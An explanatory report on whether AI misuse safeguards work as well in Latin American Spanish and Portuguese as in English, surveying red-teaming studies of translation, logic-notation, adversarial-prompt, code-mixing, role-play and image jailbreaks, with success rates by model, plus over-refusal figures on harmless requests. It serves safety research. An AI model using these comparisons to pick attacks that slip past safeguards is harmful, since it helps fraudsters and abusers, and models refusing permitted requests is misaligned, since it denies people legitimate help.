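# Gaps in AI misuse safeguards for Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking Latin America

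## What safeguards against AI misuse exist, and what would count as a gap?

AI misuse safeguards are the measures companies take to keep people from using AI systems for purposes such as fraud, harassment, weapons-making and recruitment into violent groups. Most concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. Developers, which build the models, run some safeguards, and platforms, the social networks and messaging services where people publish what a chatbot wrote, run others.

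Many of these measures rely mostly on English data and tests, while most people in Latin America speak Spanish or Portuguese. A safeguard that works in English may or may not work as well in those languages, and the result can vary by model and by safeguard.

### One request, four layers

Suppose a man in Monterrey asks a chatbot, in everyday Mexican Spanish, for a Facebook post that announces a tax refund from the SAT, Mexico's tax authority, and links to a form asking for bank details. He tells the chatbot that the refund does not exist.

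The first obstacle is the model's safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. This follows pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast collection of text and picks up Spanish along with everything else. In the best-known safety training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model does much of the comparing, guided by written principles. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the research around them, and concluded that developers do safety training predominantly with English data. A model can therefore write fluent Spanish even though its refusal training was mostly in English. Only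 testing can show how well its refusals carry over to Spanish. The man may also try a jailbreak, a prompt built to make a model give help that its safety training should withhold.

Many developers add a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the prompt, the answer or both and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or flags it for review. A low threshold stops more fraud but also more honest messages, including genuine reminders from the SAT. Guard models learn from examples labelled by people or other models, so the languages they cover depend on the languages of those examples. Mustafa and Wu point out that tools researchers build for multilingual safety often inherit the language mix of their training data.

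Account monitoring detects misuse from patterns in a user's behaviour over time. One post about a tax refund could come from an accountant, but forty versions in an afternoon, each naming a different bank, suggest a criminal business. The developer's software flags such patterns, staff investigate, and the company can suspend or ban the account. By then the first posts may already be in circulation, and the user can try to open another account. Monitoring also requires the model to run on servers the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and run it privately. The developer then has no account to ban, and a skilled user can remove most of the model's safety training.

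If he gets his text and posts it in a dozen neighbourhood groups, the platform's moderation applies. Automated filters score the post, users may report it, and human moderators decide some of the unclear cases. The platform has access to the post but not to the conversation that produced it. If he instead sent the text through an end-to-end encrypted service such as WhatsApp, the company could not read it in transit and would have to rely on user reports and the account's behaviour.

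Four layers of safeguards provide ample protection if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two layers each miss 20 in 100 harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 4 in 100 requests get past both. If they miss the same requests because both were trained mainly on English and on little Mexican slang, 20 in 100 get past both. Language is a plausible cause of such shared failures, which is one reason to consider it even where each layer seems adequate by itself.

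A test may cover only some safeguards. Sending prompts to a model through the developer's programming interface tests its safety training, and perhaps a guard model, but not how fast the developer bans fraudsters or how well Facebook moderates in Spanish.

### Counting failures

Developers and outside researchers red-team AI systems, deliberately probing them for harmful behaviour so that it can be corrected. They usually measure the results by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer.

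If a model given ten harmful prompts in English refuses six, gives real help with three, and answers the last too vaguely to help anyone, its attack success rate (ASR) is 30% and its refusal rate is 60%. The two rates do not add up to 100% because an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. Such answers matter when testing in other languages, because a model that misunderstands a slang term may give an irrelevant answer, which counts as safe even though no safeguard prevented harm.

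If the model helps with four of the same ten prompts in Spanish, the ASR rises from 30% to 40% because of a single prompt. With three harmful answers out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so a test this small cannot show a difference of ordinary size between languages.

Each study also sets its own threshold for what counts as "harmful", and a stricter one might count the vague tenth answer as a success for the attacker. Many studies use a model judge, a language model that reads the answers and grades them. If the judge grades less reliably in Spanish than in English, an apparent difference in safety may come from the grading. For both reasons, an ASR of 30% in one study is hard to compare with 40% in another, while two figures from the same study are usually easier to compare.

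Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. To measure it, the tester needs another ten prompts that are all harmless, such as a question about how to recognise a fake message from the SAT. If the model declines two, its over-refusal rate is 20%. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0% on ASR but 100% on over-refusal, so ASR alone is a poor measure of quality. Mustafa and Wu want safety tests to examine wrongful refusals as seriously as missed harms.

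### Three kinds of gap

A gap is a difference in a model's protection between languages. A model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% in both English and Spanish is badly protected, but it has no gap between the two.

A *language gap* is a difference in protection when someone makes the same request in another language. For example, a homework assistant whose maker has told it to give hints and never full solutions would have a language gap if it gave a hint to a pupil who asked in English for the answer to an equation, but gave the answer when the pupil asked in Spanish.

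A *local-knowledge gap* is a failure to recognise harm because doing so requires knowledge of regional slang, groups, institutions or events. Suppose a school chatbot must not discuss alcohol with children. It recognises "beer" and the standard Spanish word, *cerveza*, but when a Mexican pupil mentions a *caguama*, it responds about sea turtles. That is the dictionary meaning, but in Mexico the word also means a bottle of beer of nearly a litre. The chatbot can make this mistake even if its Spanish is otherwise excellent. The Monterrey fraud also involves local knowledge, to a lesser extent, because SAT is a tax authority in Mexico and a university entrance exam in the United States.

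An *enforcement gap* is a difference in how fully a company applies its own rules across languages or countries. For example, a marketplace might forbid reselling concert tickets above face value and use software that flags such listings equally well everywhere. Its staff might still remove them within a day in the United States but leave them up for weeks in Paraguay, because nobody is assigned to review the flagged listings there.

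Different gaps require different tests. A translated test uses prompts translated from one language, usually English, into another without changing the content. It can reveal the language gap in the homework assistant, but it would miss the *caguama* problem because a translator would render "beer" as *cerveza*. Finding that problem requires a locally written test, based on the slang, institutions, laws and threats of a particular country. Neither kind of test can reveal an unattended queue in Paraguay if it only involves questioning a chatbot. The gaps also require different remedies. More Spanish examples in safety training might fix the homework assistant but still leave the chatbot interpreting *caguama* as a turtle.

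### Plenty of text, from many countries

The best-known multilingual failures come from low-resource languages, those with little digital text for a model to learn from. Mustafa and Wu cite two tests. In MultiJail, published by Yue Deng and colleagues in 2024, prompts in low-resource languages led to harmful outputs about three times as often as prompts in high-resource ones. In S-Eval, the safety score fell from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili. A language with many speakers can still be low-resource. Researchers commonly class Bengali this way, although it has around 230 million native speakers.

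Spanish is in a different position. It has the second-highest share of the world's web pages, though far behind English, according to Instituto Cervantes' *Spanish* (2025), the yearly survey by Spain's public body for promoting the language. Portuguese has less text than Spanish but a great deal more than Swahili or Bengali. It would be a mistake, then, to carry the MultiJail result over to Mexico or Brazil. (The region's Indigenous languages are another matter; safety tests largely ignore them.)

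Mustafa and Wu distinguish data scarcity, a shortage of training text, from evaluation scarcity, a shortage of benchmarks designed for a language. A language can have enough training text and still lack benchmarks. Only 8 of their 37 benchmarks consist entirely of material by native authors, while 25 combine native, translated and machine-made material. Seven cover a single language other than English. None of these is in Spanish, and the one in Portuguese measures general ability, with no particular focus on safety.

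Nor is the text all from one place. Spain has about 47 million native speakers, roughly a tenth of the total for the Spanish-speaking countries, and Mexico has 130 million, more than a quarter. Brazil, with over 200 million inhabitants, outnumbers Portugal about twenty to one. Developers do not generally publish how their training text divides between countries, so nobody outside can say whether a model has read Mexican and Brazilian writing in anything like these proportions. What it has certainly read is a mixture, and quite ordinary words change meaning within it:

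- *Torta* is a filled roll in Mexico and a cake in Argentina.
- *Guagua* is a bus in Cuba and a baby in Chile.
- *Propina* is a tip in Spanish. In Portugal it is a university fee, and in Brazil it is a bribe.

The last of these could cause errors in a real filter. A sentence about paying the *propina* is innocuous in Lisbon but may describe a crime in Brasília. A reader who knows where the writer lives can usually tell the meaning from context, and a capable model often can too, but short posts provide little context. People also mix languages, especially near borders. About three million people along Brazil's frontier know and use Spanish, according to Instituto Cervantes' *Los hablantes potenciales de español en Brasil ya son el 9 %* (2026).

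### How many people this concerns

*El español supera los 640 millones de usuarios potenciales* (Monreal, 2026) cites the newest Cervantes yearbook, which reports that Spanish passed 640 million potential users in 2026, more than 520 million of them native speakers. According to the previous year's country figures, Spanish-speaking countries had 459 million native speakers. Excluding Spain and Equatorial Guinea, about 411 million were in the Americas.

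Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) provides the widest comparison of AI use. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The estimates use anonymised data about how people use Microsoft's own products, adjusted for devices, Internet access and population. The table shows these estimates next to the 2025 speaker figures.

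| Country | Native Spanish speakers, 2025 | AI users, first half of 2025 | AI users, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 130.0 million | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| Colombia | 52.1 million | 20.4% | 24.5% |
| Argentina | 46.9 million | 17.8% | 21.9% |
| Peru | 29.6 million | 13.4% | 16.4% |
| Venezuela | 28.6 million | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| Chile | 19.3 million | 19.6% | 22.7% |
| Brazil | (Portuguese-speaking) | 15.6% | 19.1% |
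| Spain | 47.3 million | 39.7% | 44.2% |

The world figure for early 2026 was 17.8%, so most of the region's large countries are slightly above it and far below Spain. Venezuela's figure may be less reliable because it is identical to those of Guyana, Suriname and French Guiana in every period, which suggests that all four share one estimate.

Microsoft's figure of 15.6% for Brazil looks low. Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre for Internet statistics, interviewed 24,535 people in person between March and August 2025. Its *50 million Brazilians already use AI* (2025) reports that 32% of Internet users aged 10 and over had used generative AI. Fifty million people is close to a quarter of all Brazilians, well above Microsoft's figure for roughly the same months, though the age ranges differ. Phone use may explain part of the difference. In Mexico, 97.3% of Internet users go online by smartphone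 and only 36.2% by computer, according to the *Encuesta Nacional sobre Disponibilidad y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información* (2026) from INEGI, the statistics office. Microsoft's software runs mainly on computers, so the company has to extrapolate a long way there. Its figure of 20.1% for Mexico, which had 104.9 million Internet users in 2025, could be too low for the same reason.

Brazil is also one of ChatGPT's three largest markets (ABC Color, *OpenAI abre su primera oficina en América Latina*, 2026), and its users send the chatbot 215 million messages a day (Batista, *OpenAI abre operação comercial no Brasil*, 2026). Among Brazilian Internet users aged 16 and over who had tried AI tools, 29% used them daily or almost daily and another 33% at least once a week (Cetic.br, *Usuários de ferramenta de inteligência artificial, por frequência de uso*). The share of Internet users who had tried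 generative AI rises with income, from 16% in the two poorest classes to 69% in the richest. Exposure to misuse may not follow the same pattern, because people who have never used a chatbot can still lose their savings to a fake tax notice written by one.

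## Do chatbots refuse harmful requests less often in Spanish and Portuguese?

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text and found that GPT-4 complied far more often. Yue Deng and colleagues found the same weakness that year with the MultiJail prompts. Translation alone has since become much less effective as an attack. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) repeated the single-message MultiJail test on newer models, and only DeepSeek's gave harmful answers to more than 10% of prompts (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili).

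The old failures and the recent improvement may not apply to Spanish and Portuguese. Several research teams have put the same requests to the same models in English and in one or both of these languages. On plain requests, most gaps between languages are a few percentage points, and the results are sometimes worse in English and sometimes worse in the other language. Gaps are wider with jailbreaks, but some models do worse in Spanish and others in English.

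### Plain requests

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set that covers crime, hacking, misinformation, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. GPT-4o, one of the six models, also labelled every answer safe, unsafe or invalid. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only the unsafe answers. As a check, native speakers labelled 100 answers in every language except Swahili. The agreement score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 in Spanish and 0.86 in English, so there is little sign that grading was much worse in Spanish.

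Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 12 of 200 plain requests in English (6%) and 8 of the same 200 in Spanish (4%). This difference is too small to show that the model is safer in Spanish. Only requests with different outcomes in the two languages are evidence of a gap. Even if all eight Spanish failures were also failures in English, that would leave just four such requests, all of which failed only in English. If language made no difference, each of the four would have been equally likely to fail only in Spanish, and all four would fail in the same language one time in eight. Researchers usually require a probability below one in twenty before they call a difference real.

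This is also the most favourable case for finding a difference, because any other overlap would mean that some requests failed only in Spanish, weakening the evidence further. Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples gives a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap, from 2 points worse in Spanish to 6 points worse in English.

GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4% of the plain requests in both English and Spanish. The largest gap among the six models was in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, which failed on 27 requests in English and only 8 in Spanish. Even in the weaker models, the gap between English and Spanish was far smaller than the gap between English and low-resource languages. The small version of Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 6% of requests in English, 8.5% in Spanish and 54% in Bengali.

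*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) is a newer and larger test that adds Portuguese. It tested eight open-weight models on variants of the same 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages, with an average of about 2,900 variants per language. To measure over-refusal, it also used harmless versions of the requests, which keep the sentence but replace its dangerous content. The table shows seven of the eight models. Apertus is a Swiss public model family, and Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

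| Model | ASR, English | ASR, Spanish | ASR, Portuguese | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, Spanish | Over-refusal, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 5.3% | 9.0% | 13.4% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 20.9% | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
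| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 33.0% | 32.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 36.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |

Llama again does worse in English, this time in a later version and with a different judge, so the result from Atil and colleagues looks less like a fluke. Apertus 70B and Olmo do better in English. Olmo's rate of 2.5% in Spanish is still low compared with its average of 13.7% across all the translated prompts. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS almost never gave a harmful answer in any of the three languages. Their gaps between languages are a fraction of a percentage point, which means little when all 2,900 prompts come from 200 requests.

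The attack success rate (ASR) is higher in Portuguese than in Spanish for all seven models, by 0.2 to 4.4 points. This might be because the models were trained on less Portuguese text. It might also be an effect of the test, because every model received the same machine-made prompts and a quirk in the Portuguese versions would affect all seven. The eighth model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, gave harmful answers to 6.0% of prompts in English and 3.7% in Portuguese, so Portuguese is not always worse than English.

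Llama 3.3 gives fewer harmful answers in Spanish, but the over-refusal columns show that it also refuses about one harmless request in eight, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in English. Apertus 70B complies more often in Spanish than in English with both harmful and harmless requests. Each model seems to have a different threshold for refusing in each language, which helps to explain the gaps.

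The absolute over-refusal figures are probably too high. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, and when they disagreed, it was often because they still considered a softened or fictional version harmful. None of the reviewers worked on Spanish or Portuguese. Also, a model that refuses requests that merely look dangerous does not necessarily refuse everyday ones. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and a Gemini 3 model, on 400 medical questions per language. The models refused no questions in English or Spanish, and GPT-5.4 refused one in Portuguese.

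The largest test by number of separate requests is M-ALERT, which Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *LLMs Lost in Translation*. It has about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages, Spanish among them but not Portuguese. Translation software produced the non-English versions, and Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, graded the answers. The models are now old, but their results were just as mixed:

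| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Mistral Small | 6.5% | 3.1% |

With 15,000 prompts, a two-point gap is too large to be sampling noise, but it can still come from the translations or the judge. It can also disappear with the next release. Llama 3 did worse in Spanish, but its direct successor, Llama 3.1, did worse in English.

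These averages also hide large differences between kinds of harm. On propaganda, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 45% of prompts in English and 2% in Spanish. On kidnapping, a crime of particular concern in parts of Latin America, it gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of prompts in English and 13.4% in Spanish. The overall score makes the model look safer in Spanish and hides the kidnapping result. The propaganda gap is wide enough to raise some doubt about the judge, because a judge that flags political text more readily in English would produce the same figures.

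### Jailbreaks

Atil and colleagues also ran the 200 requests through two published types of jailbreak. One rewrites the request in formal logic notation. The other surrounds it with text designed to stop the model from refusing, and they used a version that earlier researchers had tuned against GPT-4o.

| Model | Logic attack, English | Logic attack, Spanish | Adversarial prompt, English | Adversarial prompt, Spanish |
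|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 19% | 0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 44% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.5% | 57% | 47.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 69% | 94.5% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 32% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 57.5% | 99% | 96.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model in the table that did worse in Spanish, and it did worse under both attacks. It failed 38 times in Spanish against 12 in English under one attack, and 29 times against 0 under the other. These differences are far larger than chance would produce. The pattern was the same on AdvBench, another set of 520 harmful requests, where Claude failed on 19.2% in Spanish against 3.5% in English under the logic attack, and on 8.1% against 0.2% with the adversarial prompt. GPT-4o again did better in Spanish, failing on 48.3% against 55.2% in English under the logic attack, and on 1.9% against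 11.0% with the adversarial prompt.

Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand unusual formats better in the languages they handle best, but that their safety training does not improve to match. This fits the results for GPT-4o and the open-weight models, where the logic attack worked more often in English. It does not fit Claude Sonnet 4, which in English usually recognised the adversarial prompt as a trick and refused, but in other languages sometimes complied.

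Claude's weakness outside English depends on both the language and the attack. The logic attack worked on 19% of requests in Spanish, compared with 2.5% in German and 6% in Chinese. The adversarial prompt worked less often in Spanish (14.5%) than in German (30.5%) or Chinese (45%). The amount of training text alone would not easily explain why Spanish goes from the weakest of the three languages to the strongest.

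Particular words may explain part of the variation. When the researchers replaced terms in the logic attack with synonyms, the success rate often changed a great deal. The 19% comes from one Spanish translation of one attack, and another translation could have produced a noticeably different number. Still, the test shows that a model can refuse plain requests equally well in two languages and be easier to jailbreak in one of them. A developer that tests only plain requests in Spanish would miss this.

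Instructing a model to check its own answer for harm is a simple partial remedy. The instruction cut Claude Sonnet 4's unsafe answers in Spanish by 87% under the logic attack and to zero under the adversarial prompt. It also removed about two-thirds of GPT-4o's unsafe Spanish answers to the logic attack. It barely helped the smaller Qwen model, possibly because that model is worse at following instructions.

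Mixing languages within a sentence can also weaken refusals. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated the two main parts of 190 harmful English requests into Spanish, leaving the rest in English. The share of unsafe answers rose from 3.2% to 10.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2.1% to 8.9% on DeepSeek, and from 11.1% to 21.6% on Mistral Small 4. All three increases are too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5.4-mini gave no unsafe answers to either version. The grading looks sound because the main judge agreed with human reviewers about harm on 178 of 185 sampled answers.

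Still, these prompts mixed languages. Software translated the two parts separately and inserted them into an English frame, which can produce a sentence that few bilingual people would write. The result is a reason for concern about mixed-language prompts on three of the four models, but it doesn't show how the models respond when the whole request is in Spanish.

### A test in Mexican Spanish

Most of these studies treat Spanish as one language. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) focused on a particular Latin American variety and used people at every stage where the other studies mostly used software.

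The team started with 363 jailbreak scenarios that 26 experienced red-teamers had written in US English for an earlier study. They cover illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour, and each has a text-only version and a version with text and an image. Two native speakers translated the scenarios into Mexican Spanish, without adapting the content to Mexico, and a third checked the translations. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the team sent every version to four commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large from the French company Mistral, and Qwen Omni from China's Alibaba.

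Nine native speakers of US English rated the English answers and nine native speakers of Mexican Spanish rated the Spanish ones, without knowing which model had written them. The scale ran from 1, "not at all harmful", to 5, "extremely harmful", and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack, which is a low threshold. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of ratings that counted as successes, so an answer that three of nine people found mildly harmful adds a third of a success. These figures are not comparable with those of Atil and colleagues.

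| Model | Text, English | Text, Spanish | With image, English | With image, Spanish | All, English | All, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 10.5% | 18.6% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 33.3% | 45.5% | 30.7% | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 36.4% | 31.9% | 34.8% | 31.2% | 35.6% |

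Across the four models, the attack success rate was 27.8% in English and 22.6% in Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well in both languages, GPT-5 and Pixtral Large did clearly better in Spanish, and Qwen Omni did somewhat worse. Qwen Omni's difference is the least certain, because when Ford and colleagues analysed how severe the harm was, not just whether it occurred, they could not rule out that the model performed the same in both languages.

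Claude Sonnet 4's weakness to attacks in Spanish does not appear here in its successor. Anthropic may have fixed it, but Ford and colleagues used different attacks, so the weakness could remain despite this result.

#### The changed ranking

Pixtral Large was by far the most vulnerable model in English, but Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. This changed mainly because Pixtral Large's attack success rate fell by 18.5 points in Spanish, while Qwen Omni's rose by 4.4. Among the safest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safer than GPT-5 in English, and the two tied in Spanish.

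A company in Mexico City that chose a model from the English scores would overestimate the difference between GPT-5 and Claude, and would expect Qwen Omni to be much safer than Pixtral Large. Subtracting a fixed amount from every English score, such as five points, would not fix this, because the models rank in a different order across languages.

Qwen Omni's lead over Pixtral Large in Spanish is only 3.6 points. Ford and colleagues report narrow intervals around that difference, but their statistical model allows for variation between scenarios and between raters, not between individual answers. Nine ratings of the same bad answer provide less information than ratings of nine different bad answers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. It would be safer to describe the two models as about equally vulnerable in Spanish than to say that their order reverses. Under either description,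 the 19-point difference between them in English does not persist in Spanish.

#### Harmful images

The second main result is that harmful images had a stronger effect in Spanish, while attacks that rely on wording had a weaker one. The result is easy to misread because it is based on comparisons within each language.

The image scenarios are of three kinds: harmful text beside a harmless picture, text placed inside a picture, and a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption. Ford and colleagues compared the third kind with the second using odds, the number of successes for each failure. (An attack that works one time in four has odds of 1 to 3.) In English, the odds of success were 1.4 times as high for harmful pictures as for text inside a picture, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In Spanish, they were 2.2 times as high. The "stronger effect" is the ratio of the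 second figure to the first, 1.58.

Harmful pictures did not necessarily get past the models more often in Spanish than in English. Text inside pictures may instead have become less effective in Spanish. Averaged over the four models, prompts with images of all kinds succeeded less often in Spanish, about 22% of the time compared with 27% in English. Harmful pictures were also the smallest group, with 63 scenarios.

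The same caution applies to the written attacks, which were compared with a reference technique of adding noise or distractions to the prompt. Role play, in which the user asks the model to play a character, had 3.2 times the reference technique's odds of success in English and 1.5 times in Spanish. All five of the other named techniques did worse relative to noise in Spanish than in English. The comparison can't show whether all five became weaker in Spanish or noise remained unusually effective.

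#### Is safety training the explanation?

Ford and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training. They argue that because people mostly give feedback on English answers, training ties a model's behaviour to the rhetoric of English jailbreaks. The same rhetoric therefore has less effect in Spanish, while the effect of pictures depends less on language.

If safety training had taught the models to recognise role-play tricks in English, those tricks should fail more often in English, but Ford and colleagues found that they failed less often. The argument could still hold if models are also more willing to play along in English, but it would then be as much about following instructions as about safety. The researchers could not test either version because they had access to the models only through the developers' programming interfaces and did not know how they had been trained.

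A simpler explanation is that translation weakened the attacks. The red-teamers wrote their scenarios in English and could choose each phrase to persuade. A faithful translation keeps the request but may lose some of that persuasiveness. Ford and colleagues argue that a cultural mismatch would weaken all attacks equally, which did not happen. But there is no reason to expect translation to do so, since role play depends heavily on tone and idiom, while a picture needs no translation. Losses in translation would produce roughly the pattern they observed. They acknowledge in their limitations that they cannot fully rule out effects of this kind for particular techniques.

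If translation is the cause, the lower Spanish figures are weak evidence of how well an attacker who writes in Mexican Spanish from the start would do. That attacker would choose phrases for their effect in Spanish, as the red-teamers did in English, and might do at least as well as they did.

Separate panels rated the English and Spanish answers, which creates another uncertainty. Raters agreed well within each panel, giving the same score about 71% of the time in English and 74% in Spanish. But the two panels may still have drawn the line between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful in different places, and that line determines what counts as a success. Ford and colleagues point out that a more lenient Mexican panel would have made every model look better in Spanish, but Qwen Omni looked worse. That rules out a uniform difference between the panels, though the Mexican raters may still have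 been more tolerant of the kind of answer Pixtral Large tends to give. Bilingual raters scoring answers in both languages could settle the question.

Every test also used a single message with no follow-up. Someone who wants help with a fraud will usually rephrase and try again after a refusal. A model that refuses the first message equally often in both languages could still comply after fewer attempts in one, and these tests cannot detect that difference.

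All four authors work for Appen, which sells data annotation and stands to gain from their recommendation that developers use native-speaking red-teamers and raters before release. However, the team has published its ratings and analysis scripts, and its finding that Spanish was safer overall does not obviously help sell testing in Spanish. The commercial interest is a better reason to be careful with the recommendations and the explanation than with the raw rates.

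The comparisons between models in the same language are the most reliable, because the same nine people rated all four models. They support the claim that English scores are a poor guide to how models rank in Spanish. Comparisons of a single model across languages are weaker, because the raters and the force of the prompts changed along with the language.

### Portuguese and the newest models

There is much less evidence for Portuguese. The test by Neuwinger and colleagues is the most direct comparison with English, but it does not test Brazilian Portuguese separately and covers only open-weight models. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) reports that jailbreaks that succeed or fail in English do the same in Portuguese. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), attacks got past a tutoring chatbot's filters 73.5% of the time in Brazilian Portuguese, compared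 with 25.1% in English, but this result concerns the filters around the model, not the model's own refusals. A Brazilian equivalent of the study by Ford and colleagues, with human translators and raters, would fill an obvious gap.

Testing chatbots in only one language cannot show whether they refuse harmful requests less often in that language than in others. In *Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models*, Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues (2025) had ten people test three models by hand, and OpenAI's o3-mini gave inappropriate answers in 35% of the safety conversations in Spanish. Without the same conversations in English, we can't tell whether that rate reflects a language gap or what determined testers would achieve in any language. The testers were also in Spain, so the results would need checking against Latin American usage.

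A search of research papers found no tests of late-2026 models, and so no matched comparison between English and Spanish or Portuguese for Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The search did not cover the developers' own safety reports, which may contain one. Older results are a poor substitute because the gap between languages changed direction between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The most recent evidence from a harmful-request test of a commercial model is for the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4-mini. It refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every mixture of English, Spanish and Chinese that Zhou and colleagues tried, but they did not report results for requests written wholly in Spanish.

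## Do tests written in the region find failures that translated tests miss?

Almost all the comparisons above used requests first written in English. Ford and colleagues kept the content of their requests the same so that only the language would change, which means they did not test for gaps in local knowledge.

Nobody has yet shown whether local tests find more failures in Latin America than translated tests do. One test, LatAm-RT, has the right design to answer this question, but its published files contain no responses from models. The best evidence comes from four Asian languages, where locally adapted prompts raised the attack success rate by 9.3 points on average. Related tests in Spain and Brazil suggest where local failures might occur, though neither compares local prompts with translated ones.

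### What translation leaves out

A test prompt about fraud written in the United States might involve a fake tax agent, a Social Security number and payment in gift cards. Even a perfect Spanish translation would describe a fraud that few people in Bogotá would fall for. Colombians are more likely to encounter *gota a gota* ("drop by drop") lenders, who offer quick cash without paperwork and use threats to collect repayment. In Brazil, many scams run through Pix, the central bank's instant payment system.

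Insults also translate badly. *Safety Is Not Universal* gives the example of "watermelon", which carries a racist stereotype in US English but not in Portuguese. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), which presents a Portuguese hate-speech dataset, reports using GPT-4o mini to translate an English collection and finding that some of the slurs no longer made sense and the phrasing was unnatural. A test translated from English is also unlikely to contain *cabecita negra*, which in Argentina is both the name of a small bird and an insult for dark-skinned people from the provinces.

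Translated tests can also miss local armed groups and laws. Mexicans sometimes call the Jalisco New Generation Cartel *las cuatro letras*, "the four letters", after its Spanish initials, CJNG. A test of violent extremism written in English is more likely to mention Islamic State. Displaying a swastika to promote Nazism is a crime in Brazil but generally protected speech in the United States, so a list of harms based on American law may omit content that is illegal in Brazil.

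None of this proves that models fail on local material. A large model was probably trained on a lot of text about Mexican cartels and may recognise the nickname. Finding out requires testing the same request in a translated version and a local one.

### LatAm-RT, a test with no results yet

LatAm-RT does this for Latin American Spanish. It covers four risk domains: fraud and exploitation, political and information harm, privacy and civic systems, and social harm and discrimination. Each scenario appears at three levels of localisation. The first is a direct machine translation from English, and the second uses neutral regional Spanish with generic institutions. The third exists in separate versions for Mexico, El Salvador, Costa Rica and Chile, with national institutions and vocabulary:

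| Country | Identity document or number | Tax authority | Electoral body | Everyday word for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | CURP, INE | SAT | INE, TEPJF | *feria* |
| El Salvador | DUI | DGII | TSE | *pisto* |
| Costa Rica | Cédula, DIMEX | Tributación Directa | TSE | *plata* |
| Chile | RUN | SII | SERVEL | *plata*, *luca* |

Some of the words mean something else outside these countries. *Feria* means a fair in most of the Spanish-speaking world, and *pisto* is a vegetable stew in Spain.

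The developers took twelve scenarios from established English test sets, and eleven passed an automated screening unanimously. Each of the eleven has six versions (one translated, one regional and four national), and each version has five framings, such as a direct request or a piece of fiction, which makes 330 prompts. They discarded 46 because the rewriting had changed the intent, which left 284.

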